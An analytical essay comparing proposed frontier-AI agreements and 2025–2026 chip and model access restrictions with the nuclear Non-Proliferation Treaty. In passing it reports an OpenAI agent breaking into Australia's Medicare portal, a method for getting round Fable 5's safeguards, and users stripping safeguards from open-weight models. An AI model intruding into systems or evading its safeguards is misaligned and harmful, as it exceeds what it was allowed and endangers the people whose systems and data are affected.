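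The same article reports that Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to champion a worldwide ban. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced legislation with similar aims. The heads of several AI companies had called that month for "pacing" development. Miotti rejects pacing because it would still lead to superintelligence, only more slowly. Earlier in the year, Lord Hunt, a member of the British upper house, had asked Britain to lead the search for an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

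These campaigns resemble the TPNW more than the NPT, because no state would have a recognised right to what others renounce. But Miotti wants the leading AI power to go first, whereas the states that negotiated the TPNW had no nuclear weapons to give up.

MIRI's researchers have worked out a prohibition in most detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the number of calculations that anyone may use to train a model:

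- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** no training.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** training only with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** no restriction.

The upper limit is low. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit. Several governments have applied extra scrutiny only to models trained with around 10²⁶ operations or more, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

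A limit on calculations weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take only 10²⁴ after

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes frontier AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. They call this regrettable but necessary. The text of the NPT contains no similar restriction, since it limits what states may do with nuclear material but not physics research.

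Inspectors would go to American and Chinese data centres as well as everyone else's. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside a monitored site. The United States and China would also check each other with their own intelligence services. Other states would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

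This design would also be governed by two classes of states. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, which could admit others. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say over changes so that the council can act quickly. The five nuclear-weapon states have a similar privilege, since they can veto amendments to the NPT.

The agreement would also keep something like the NPT's 1967 cutoff date, because it would halt new training above the limit but let people continue using existing models, many of which exceed it. An American company would keep a product that a Brazilian company could no longer build. If Brazilians can use the product, this gap matters less than the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, but Americans would still own the product.

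Others have proposed similar limits by different means. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combined principles from the NPT with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every party to the same ban. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) would build some of the limits into the chips, so that a large cluster could shut down if it passed a set threshold. They suggest that experts lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Even under a uniform rule, whoever issued the licences for such chips would have a good deal of power over their users.

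### The designs against the NPT's articles

The table compares the four designs that come closest to a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence between rivals, so it doesn't fit the same headings.

| NPT article | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Global halt (Scher and colleagues) | Ban on superintelligence (Miotti) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IX: five states count as nuclear-weapon states | Any compliant state may buy chips; five suppliers control them | Any member may build frontier AI to the common standard | Nobody may train new frontier models; existing ones stay in use | Nobody may build superintelligence; other AI continues |
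| II: other states renounce the bomb | Frontier training without oversight | Frontier AI below the common standard | Large training runs and related research | Superintelligence |
| III: inspection of non-nuclear states | International agency, in all member states | Central body and other members, in all member states | Inspectors in all large data centres, plus American and Chinese intelligence | "Trust but verify"; no inspector named |
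| III: no nuclear supplies without safeguards | No advanced chips without compliance | No advanced chips or large-scale cloud computing for outsiders | Export controls on outsiders | Export controls and sanctions on outsiders |
| IV: help with peaceful uses | Chips, skills and infrastructure | Contributions from the countries that gain most | AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Protection from superintelligence |
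| VI: duty to negotiate disarmament | Same regulation as other members | Same regulation, and sharing of benefits | Immediate halt | Same ban as other members |

Belfield and O'Keefe would put the strongest states under the same rules as everyone else, unlike the NPT. American AI companies would face the same inspections as South African ones, but a South African diplomat could still object that a handful of governments decide who gets chips. An equivalent of Article VI that addressed this objection would be a promise to share control over supply, for example by giving buyers a vote on who loses access or by helping them make chips themselves. O'Keefe goes part of the way by suggesting procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members.

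The global halt demands the most from the leading states. Article VI lets the nuclear powers keep their weapons while they negotiate, but the halt would bind the United States and China as soon as the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to accept the agreement, and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building.

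Governments may also want frontier AI for themselves. O'Keefe thinks his scheme would work best if private companies did most of the development, and warns that states may find it harder to regulate their own projects than their companies' projects. If the American and Chinese armed forces trained models that no inspector could see, the two countries would in effect have the position the NPT gives its five nuclear-weapon states, without promising anything in return.

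## How excluded states reacted to restricted frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Governments have adopted none of the proposed AI treaties, and no state has a recognised right to the best systems. Access has still been unequal, because American companies make the strongest models and design most of the chips that run them. Since January 2025, American officials and one American company have decided several times which foreigners could have these models or chips. The reactions of excluded states are the best available evidence of how governments would respond to a formal division into two classes.

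### The chip tiers of January 2025

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier American controls on AI chips had applied to China and, from 2023, to several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The new rule sorted the whole world into three tiers. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists each tier's members, and the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains the terms.

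| Tier | Countries | American AI chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Taiwan | Essentially unlimited |
| Middle | All the rest, including Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Brazil and the UAE | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or twice that under an agreement with Washington |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, plus Macau | Almost none |

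Companies could avoid the middle tier's cap if the American government approved their security. An approved American cloud company had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and could place up to 7 per cent of it in any one middle-tier country. Such a company with a million chips could put 70,000 in Poland, more than the cap allowed all of Poland's unapproved buyers together. Poland could have had large data centres under the rule, but American companies would probably have owned the largest.

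The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives two kinds of reason for the restrictions. Officials feared that advanced models would help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also cited a 2018 law under which national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science and technology. An ally could share the fears about misuse and still object to the goal of leadership, which implied that the ally should stay behind.

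Allies were the first to complain. On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern and argued that the Union's co-operation with the United States made the Union an economic opportunity and "not a security risk". The rule put ten of the Union's 27 member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle one, although they share a single market. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members of the parliament told the Commission that the rule endangered a common European approach to AI. They scheduled a debate for 11 February, without a resolution.

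The tiers also divided NATO. The Carnegie Endowment says almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle tier, though the published list leaves 19 there. Poland, Turkey and the Baltic states were under American nuclear protection but had only limited access to American chips.

Poland's reaction is the best documented. Two days after the announcement, its foreign ministry raised the matter with the American ambassador, who agreed to further consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). On 27 January, Poland's computing society, PTI, wrote to the American embassy to ask for a place in the first category "as a close ally". Its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025) cites the American soldiers in Poland, Polish purchases of American weapons, and Polish service in Iraq and Afghanistan.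 A deputy minister later told a parliamentary committee that the new American government would consider comments on the limits until 15 May, Polskie Radio (2025) reported.

Some Poles worried less about their country's rank than about whether it could ever build its own systems. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had led a state-funded AI research centre, wrote that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence" (quoted in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries*, 2025). The Polish foreign-policy institute PISM warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that such countries might have to import the most advanced models. It also expected unequal access to cause tension inside the European Union.

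Switzerland, which is in neither NATO nor the European Union, lobbied Washington for full access to AI chips. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, criticised the US restrictions in a newspaper interview in January 2025, according to blue News' *USA restricts Swiss access to AI computer chips* (2025). By April his officials had hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports that the government would not discuss the details).

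The UAE had already made concessions. Under the 2023 controls, its leading AI company, G42, needed a licence to buy Nvidia's chips. After months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed equipment made by China's Huawei and took Microsoft as a partner. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 rule partly as an attempt to turn such deals into a standard procedure, because negotiating them one at a time was too slow.

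### The withdrawal of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The European Commission welcomed the decision.

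Poland, Switzerland and the European Union got what they asked for within four months, but their complaints were not the only reason. Nvidia and the software company Oracle had lobbied intensely against the rule. PBS News' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025), an Associated Press report, attributes the repeal to complaints from both the industry and other countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had told senators that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they could not count on American supply. The companies' interests coincided with those of the governments that wanted to buy from them. The new president also had little reason to defend his predecessor's policy.

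The withdrawal gave no country a right to chips. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, promised to share technology with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries, so Washington would still decide whom to trust. His department said it would issue a replacement rule but did not describe it. That week President Trump was touring the Gulf, where he and the Emirati president announced plans for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

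The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described the tiers as the start of a "two-tiered world order" and said they were unlikely to work and might have the opposite of the intended effect. The rule never took full effect, so nobody can test that prediction. Companies argued that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Biden administration replied that China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western chips for its own use and had few to export.

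### Claude Mythos Preview and India's request

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Most were American, and they included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic restricted the model because it could find weaknesses in software on a large scale, which someone could use to repair a bank's systems or to break into them.

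No Indian company was given access. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting to assess the danger to the country's financial system, and officials opened talks with the United States. Techlusive (2026), relying on reports in the Economic Times and by Bloomberg, says that India asked for "equitable access", especially for companies running banks, telephone networks and power supplies. American officials hesitated because more users meant more chances of misuse. They also worried that wider use would leave less computing capacity for their own government.

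Indian commentators wanted a say in the rules as well as access. *Mythos challenge*, an Indian Express editorial, asks whether a single company should decide who gets such a model first, and what would happen when China produced one. It argues that India's huge market and the data its users supply entitle it to take part when governments write the rules. The Indian government reportedly sought only the use of an American model for Indian companies. It held the talks with Washington, although Anthropic had chosen the original users.

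In early June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, provided that each met its security requirements. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries:

- Australia, Canada and New Zealand
- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
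- India, Japan and South Korea

Twelve of these 14 had been in the top tier of the abandoned chip rule. The exceptions were India, which had just asked for access, and Switzerland, which had hired lobbyists a year earlier. Anthropic had its own reasons for choosing organisations that run important infrastructure, so the overlap doesn't show that it was following the old list. But Anthropic and the Biden administration, working separately, had favoured nearly the same countries. None of the countries named was in Africa, Latin America or the Gulf.

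Excluded countries could still benefit from the programme. Anthropic said early participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and a Kenyan bank that uses the same software as JPMorgan benefits when the supplier fixes it. But the bank could not search its own systems with the model and would have to hope that someone else's search covered them. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also joined the programme, which gave Poland an indirect connection to it.

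### The directive of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 was mostly for vetted organisations, as DW reported. Three days later, a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order applied both inside and outside the United States, including to the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A government official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

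The directive was in one way harsher than the chip rule, because it barred all foreigners from using Fable 5. Britain, Japan and Germany had been in the chip rule's top tier in 2025, but in June 2026 their citizens were barred along with Russians. Even Britain and France, which the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, were now among the excluded.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and said that this revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for that reason, though it also had a commercial interest in opposing the recall. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the national security concern, so outsiders could not weigh the government's reasons against the company's. It accepted that a government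 should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a law with a transparent and fair procedure.

Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that allies had had wider access to Mythos for less than two weeks when the order came. The order may not have ended that access completely, because Anthropic said its other models, which would include the older Mythos Preview, were unaffected. Winter-Levy et al. also write that the administration held back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

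The order changed what allies argued about. Li (2026) reports in *G7 AI fight moves to who controls frontier model access* that debate in the Group of Seven (the United States and six of its richest allies) moved that month from regulation and safety pledges to access, including who could use the strongest systems, on what conditions, and whether a government could switch them off. The Polish and Swiss complaints of 2025 had been about how many chips they could buy. A country that had bought 50,000 chips at least had them in its own buildings, but it can lose access to a model running on American computers in an afternoon.

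Governments have drawn different lessons. Winter-Levy and colleagues list several strategies that they have adopted or that analysts recommend:

- build national models
- pool money with other countries to build frontier models and hardware
- control a part of the supply chain that the Americans need
- put effort into using AI quickly and widely
- bet on a new kind of technology

They favour control of the supply chain because it is useful in almost any future. The Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply machines and memory that chip-making depends on, already have that leverage, but most countries have nothing comparable. Many governments have made no serious move. Inaction may be reasonable for a country that could never afford a frontier model, and the restrictions did end, but it leaves the country dependent on decisions in Washington.

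### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, neither of which mentions any other country. They are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one calls the subject AI. The United States promised another exchange by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and China promised one in November.

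On 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The agreement therefore doesn't limit what either country may build or seek concessions from other countries, which makes it closer to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow than to the NPT.

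Other countries have an interest in such a channel, since an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory can reach them. In June an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia received no prompt warning even though it is a close American ally and was in the top chip tier, and a direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have helped it.

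Görgen wrote a few days after the dialogue was announced, but he mainly criticised a voluntary agreement on internal controls that Trump and the leading AI companies had signed on 29 September. The agreement requires no reports to any public authority. He describes governments in poorer countries as watching "from the sidelines" while companies and the White House settle who has authority over the models. This is one commentator's judgement, not a statement by those governments. The complaint he identifies is about who makes the decisions, so neither better chips nor a subscription to Fable would answer it.

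### The UN's dialogue

All United Nations member states can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with an international scientific panel of 40 experts to inform it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel has begun to publish, and Görgen cites its brief on AI agents that act against their makers' intentions.

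The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has little power. It covers only civil uses of AI, and its meetings end in a non-binding summary by the chairs. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any centralized control of AI by international bodies. India or Kenya can therefore state a grievance in front of the United States in Geneva, but cannot make it share a model or explain why it has withdrawn one. Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty were similarly unable to make nuclear-armed states disarm.

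### Likeness to the grievances over the NPT

Some of these complaints closely resemble older ones. Middle-tier countries had no say in the chip limits, just as Iran had none in the nuclear suppliers' rules. Poland and Switzerland objected more to their own place in the tiers than to the tiers themselves, much as Jaswant Singh's defence of India's nuclear tests was partly a demand to join the nuclear powers. The Indian Express called for a share in making the rules, which is closer to South Africa's objection to minority rule.

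The main grievance over the NPT is that the five nuclear-weapon states broke their side of a bargain. Excluded states had no equivalent grievance over AI, because none of them had given anything up in an agreement. Poland never agreed to forgo frontier models, and the United States never promised to share them or to stop developing its own. Polish computer scientists who argued that their country deserved better therefore had to appeal to its record as a military ally.

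That may be why the complaints were fairly mild and mostly practical. Governments asked for consultations, hired lobbyists or negotiated for their own companies, and most had no specific demand left once Washington lifted the restriction. But the evidence covers less than two years, and the restrictions were brief, with some never fully in force. Indefinite exclusion from much stronger systems could produce a different reaction even without a treaty.

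The UAE came closest to making a bargain. The Emirati company G42 gave up its Chinese investments and equipment, and in return the United States licensed it to buy chips. If the United States stopped the chip sales while G42 was still keeping to those terms, the UAE could complain, as Egypt does about the NPT, that it had kept its side of the bargain and the other side had not.

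## Whether a two-tier AI bargain would hold or erode

A treaty on frontier AI would give many more governments cause for complaint. Suppose the United States, China and a few others could train the most capable models, while Brazil, India and most other states agreed to stay below a limit and accept inspection in return for chips and the use of finished models. The bargain could fail if governments cheated or left, as North Korea left the NPT. It could also erode even if every government complied, because a company might publish a powerful model or researchers might find a much cheaper way to train one. Nuclear technology has leaked too. From the 1980s a Pakistani network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but the buyers still had to build the plants and find the uranium.

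### The case for each outcome

Few states could train a frontier model in defiance of such a bargain. Belfield counts far fewer companies making advanced chips than making controlled nuclear goods. Cost is a further barrier. Extrapolating from past growth, he expects a frontier training run in 2030 to use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. The data centre would need tens of millions of chips, 5 gigawatts of electricity (as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce), and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The largest cloud companies have already quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. North Korea built a bomb with one of the world's poorest economies, but it could not pay for such a data centre.

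Suppliers could also keep up the pressure by withholding each new generation of chips, whereas a centrifuge can enrich uranium for decades. If only a few states could compete, the leading powers would have few offenders to coerce. In Coe and Vaynman's model, having few offenders is a condition for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

The opposing case rests on AI's usefulness. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because a state either has one or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat it. The value of AI is continuous, so each improvement is useful to a hospital, a bank or an army. Malaysia could renounce nuclear weapons without losing anything it used, but if it renounced better AI, it would lose some benefit every year, and more as the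 models improved.

Frontier AI is also software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and private companies own it. The five nuclear-weapon states control their own warheads and have no commercial reason to share them. An AI company earns money by spreading its product, and some companies publish their models to win users. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that a nuclear-style regime might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he looks to the rules on genetic engineering. A frontier model fits the first description during training and the second once somebody has published it.

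### Whether inspectors could check the limit

A 5-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide. Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz summarises, thinks inspectors could reduce the difficulties of checking AI to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled. He says this would require rules that cover things inspectors can verify, such as chips, and governments would have to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

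The second condition takes time to meet. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the first arms-control treaties relied on satellites and other intelligence. Scher and colleagues would leave many details of their proposed agreement to later talks, as the NPT left safeguards to agreements between each state and the IAEA. Leaving details until later was workable for uranium, but an AI agency could spend several years on its inspection rules and find that the limit it meant to enforce no longer covered the dangerous models.

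Better training methods would cause that problem. On the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the calculations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes the whole of Belfield's 5-gigawatt data centre now. After five years, with the same chips and the same training time, it would take

5 ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 0.02 gigawatts

or about 20 megawatts, which is smaller than many ordinary commercial data centres. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed far less since 1945. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that many countries would go nuclear once the cost of a bomb fell "by a factor of two to five times", as quoted in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. At a third each year, the calculations for a given AI capability would fall fivefold in about eighteen months.

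Belfield concedes that his schemes would be much less attractive if better methods, or training spread over many small sites, made large data centres unnecessary. An agency could lower the limit every year to keep pace, but each cut would bring more ordinary computing under inspection and give more companies a reason to object.

Critics of the comparison also say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* answers that most proliferation crises were disputes over where that line lay, and that governments settled it by negotiation. Iran's enrichment is the obvious example. But inspectors can measure how close enriched uranium is to weapons grade. No comparable measurement exists for an AI model that finds software flaws, because a bank repairing its systems and a thief breaking into them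 need the same skill.

### How fast the lead passes to others

The gap between the best closed models, which only their makers control, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, shows how long the upper tier might keep an advantage. The two main sources on this gap are Epoch AI, which collects its measurements in *Open-weight models*, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI published its first public comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026.

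| Measured by | Ability | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The trend is unclear. The general gap widened slightly, AISI found the cyber gap narrowing, and Epoch AI's later figure comes from a different test. But every figure is under a year, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb of 1945, even with spies inside the project.

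AISI's July figure rests mainly on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also warns that the July figure does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

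A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A country that misused imported reactors could lose its fuel supply, but nobody can withdraw a model like GLM-5.3 once its developer has released the weights. AISI points out that users can then strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines where no one is watching.

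The short lag weakens the bargain's limit, because a group that wants a dangerous model only has to wait. It also reduces the inequality between the tiers, because Kenya can download something close to the frontier without breaking any promise. A treaty that stopped publication would stop such groups from getting models this way, but it would also leave countries like Kenya fully dependent on the upper tier and give them more reason to resent the division.

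The lag also depends on choices that governments could change. Z.ai and DeepSeek, which made the two open models AISI tested, are Chinese, so an agreement among American allies would not stop them from publishing their models. Washington has not made open models a priority either. Its voluntary reviews of frontier models leave them out, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The lag could also grow. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a future in which progress is fast, American export controls hold, and companies learn to block distillation, the practice of training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States would then have the means and the motive to restrict its best systems.

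### What the lower tier would give up

Most states would give up very little by promising not to train frontier models, because they could not afford to train them anyway. Nigeria made a similar promise about nuclear weapons and kept it without difficulty. Japan could renounce nuclear weapons and still run reactors for electricity, enrich uranium and separate plutonium, but frontier training has no separate civil version. The model that might help design a weapon is often the same one that writes software and reads medical scans.

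The loss therefore depends on whether members could use the models they had agreed not to make. If they could, Brazil would mainly lose the profits of an AI industry it was unlikely to have, and would buy frontier models much as it buys airliners. If the supplier could cut off access, as the American government did to every foreign user in June 2026, the loss would be much larger. It would also grow over time as the country's hospitals and tax offices came to depend on the foreign model.

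France, India and the United Arab Emirates would give up more than most states in the lower tier, because they have the money or the engineers to try to build frontier AI. Their position resembles that of Sweden and West Germany in the 1960s, and their participation would matter most to an agreement. Most of the others would be like Malaysia under the NPT, with reasons to complain but little to gain by leaving.

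### Whether Washington and Beijing agree first

The NPT began with an understanding between the two superpowers, which the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 lacked. The plan asked the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections at once, while the United States promised to give up its own bombs later. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* recounts how Moscow demanded a rewrite and the diplomats haggled until the first Soviet test in 1949, after which there was almost no chance of agreement. The United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

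The Baruch Plan had wide support. The abstract of a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), concludes that radical schemes to control dangerous technologies can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The same may be true of support from the company heads who called for slower AI development in September 2026.

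In the NPT, most non-nuclear states accepted almost the same sequence that Moscow had refused in the Baruch Plan, with inspection first and disarmament at some later date. They could accept it because few of them were close to building a bomb, whereas the Soviet Union was three years away from one when it refused. The Baruch Plan's failure is therefore a better guide to how China would respond to a similar AI bargain than to how Brazil would. An American plan that froze China in second place would probably fail for the same reason.

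According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues trace the NPT to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability and doubt that the great powers will agree on AI until they share an idea of what would make the competition stable. Washington and Beijing are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI as capable as people would not end this vulnerability. If he is right, neither country needs to fear that accepting a limit on AI would leave it defenceless, but they also lack the urgent fear that brought the superpowers together in the 1960s.

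A freeze today would lock in a much smaller advantage than one in 1946 would have, which is encouraging. The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, whereas American AI models now lead Chinese ones by about seven months, according to an estimate cited by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. But Hatz summarises a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, because each has reason to cut corners on safety. The dialogue that the American and Chinese governments announced in September 2026 has so far dealt with warnings and testing methods, not limits.

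An agreement between the United States and China would make enforcement possible, since they could act together against an offender instead of competing for its friendship. But if they presented other countries with a finished text, as the superpowers did with the NPT's first two articles, those countries would have their first grievance.

### How members could leave

A state that leaves the NPT keeps its plants, scientists and uranium, and has to give only three months' notice. A state that left an AI agreement would keep its chips, but they would soon be out of date, and it would immediately lose access to any model running on foreign computers. An AI bargain would therefore be harder for the lower tier to leave than the NPT. The leading states would face no such penalty. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and left six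 months later.

Finke gives the fullest treatment of withdrawal. He assumes an agreement between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used in training. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest frontier data centres have taken about that long to build. If a state outside the agreement bought the chips and started building, members could withdraw before it overtook them. Four months is a little longer than the NPT's notice period but shorter than those in most of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites. If a member secretly prepared for a large training run before giving notice, the others would have little time to react. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could build frontier AI.

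One of his comparisons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, was itself an unequal bargain. It limited battleships and allowed Japan three tons for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. Resentment was not its only motive, since Japan was also expanding in China and wanted a bigger fleet. Still, nothing in the NPT's history is as good an example of a second-rank power ending an agreement that had fixed its rank. Japan could leave because it had the shipyards to compete. Few members of an AI agreement would have the equivalent, though China certainly would.

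### The nuclear calculation applied to AI

The earlier worked example, in which building a bomb had a net value of −3.8, can also describe a lower-tier government deciding whether to train a forbidden model. The numbers are again invented, and only the direction of each change is based on evidence.

If the government can download a model four months behind the frontier, the value of having its own falls from 10 to, say, 3. If new models are no longer published and its access to foreign ones has been unreliable, the value returns to 10.

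In Belfield's projections, the cost of frontier AI rises from 4 to 8. The cost of reaching a fixed capability then falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level, if spending falls in proportion to the estimated number of calculations needed.

Losing access to new chips would hurt a government more than most sanctions, because it would soon need replacements. But inspectors would be less likely to catch cheating on AI than on nuclear weapons, and no supplier has yet punished anyone under an AI treaty. For example, if the penalty is 8 and the chance of detection is 50%, the expected penalty is 4.

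The expected loss from a rival's response falls from 4.8 for nuclear weapons to perhaps 0.5 for AI. A government might prevent a neighbour from building a bomb by showing restraint, but the neighbour will probably get an AI model whatever the government does.

| Case | Value | Cost | Penalties | Loss from rival | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon, original example | 10 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 | −3.8 |
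| AI, good open-weight models available | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| AI, no open models and unreliable access | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| The same, two years later | 10 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 | +4.6 |

In the first years, the government stays in the bargain almost entirely because training the model costs too much. After two years the same model costs a ninth as much, and the government would train it if it valued the model at more than 5.4. It might value the model at less than that, since the leading states would have better ones by then. But the model could still be worth a great deal to a government that wanted it as a weapon.

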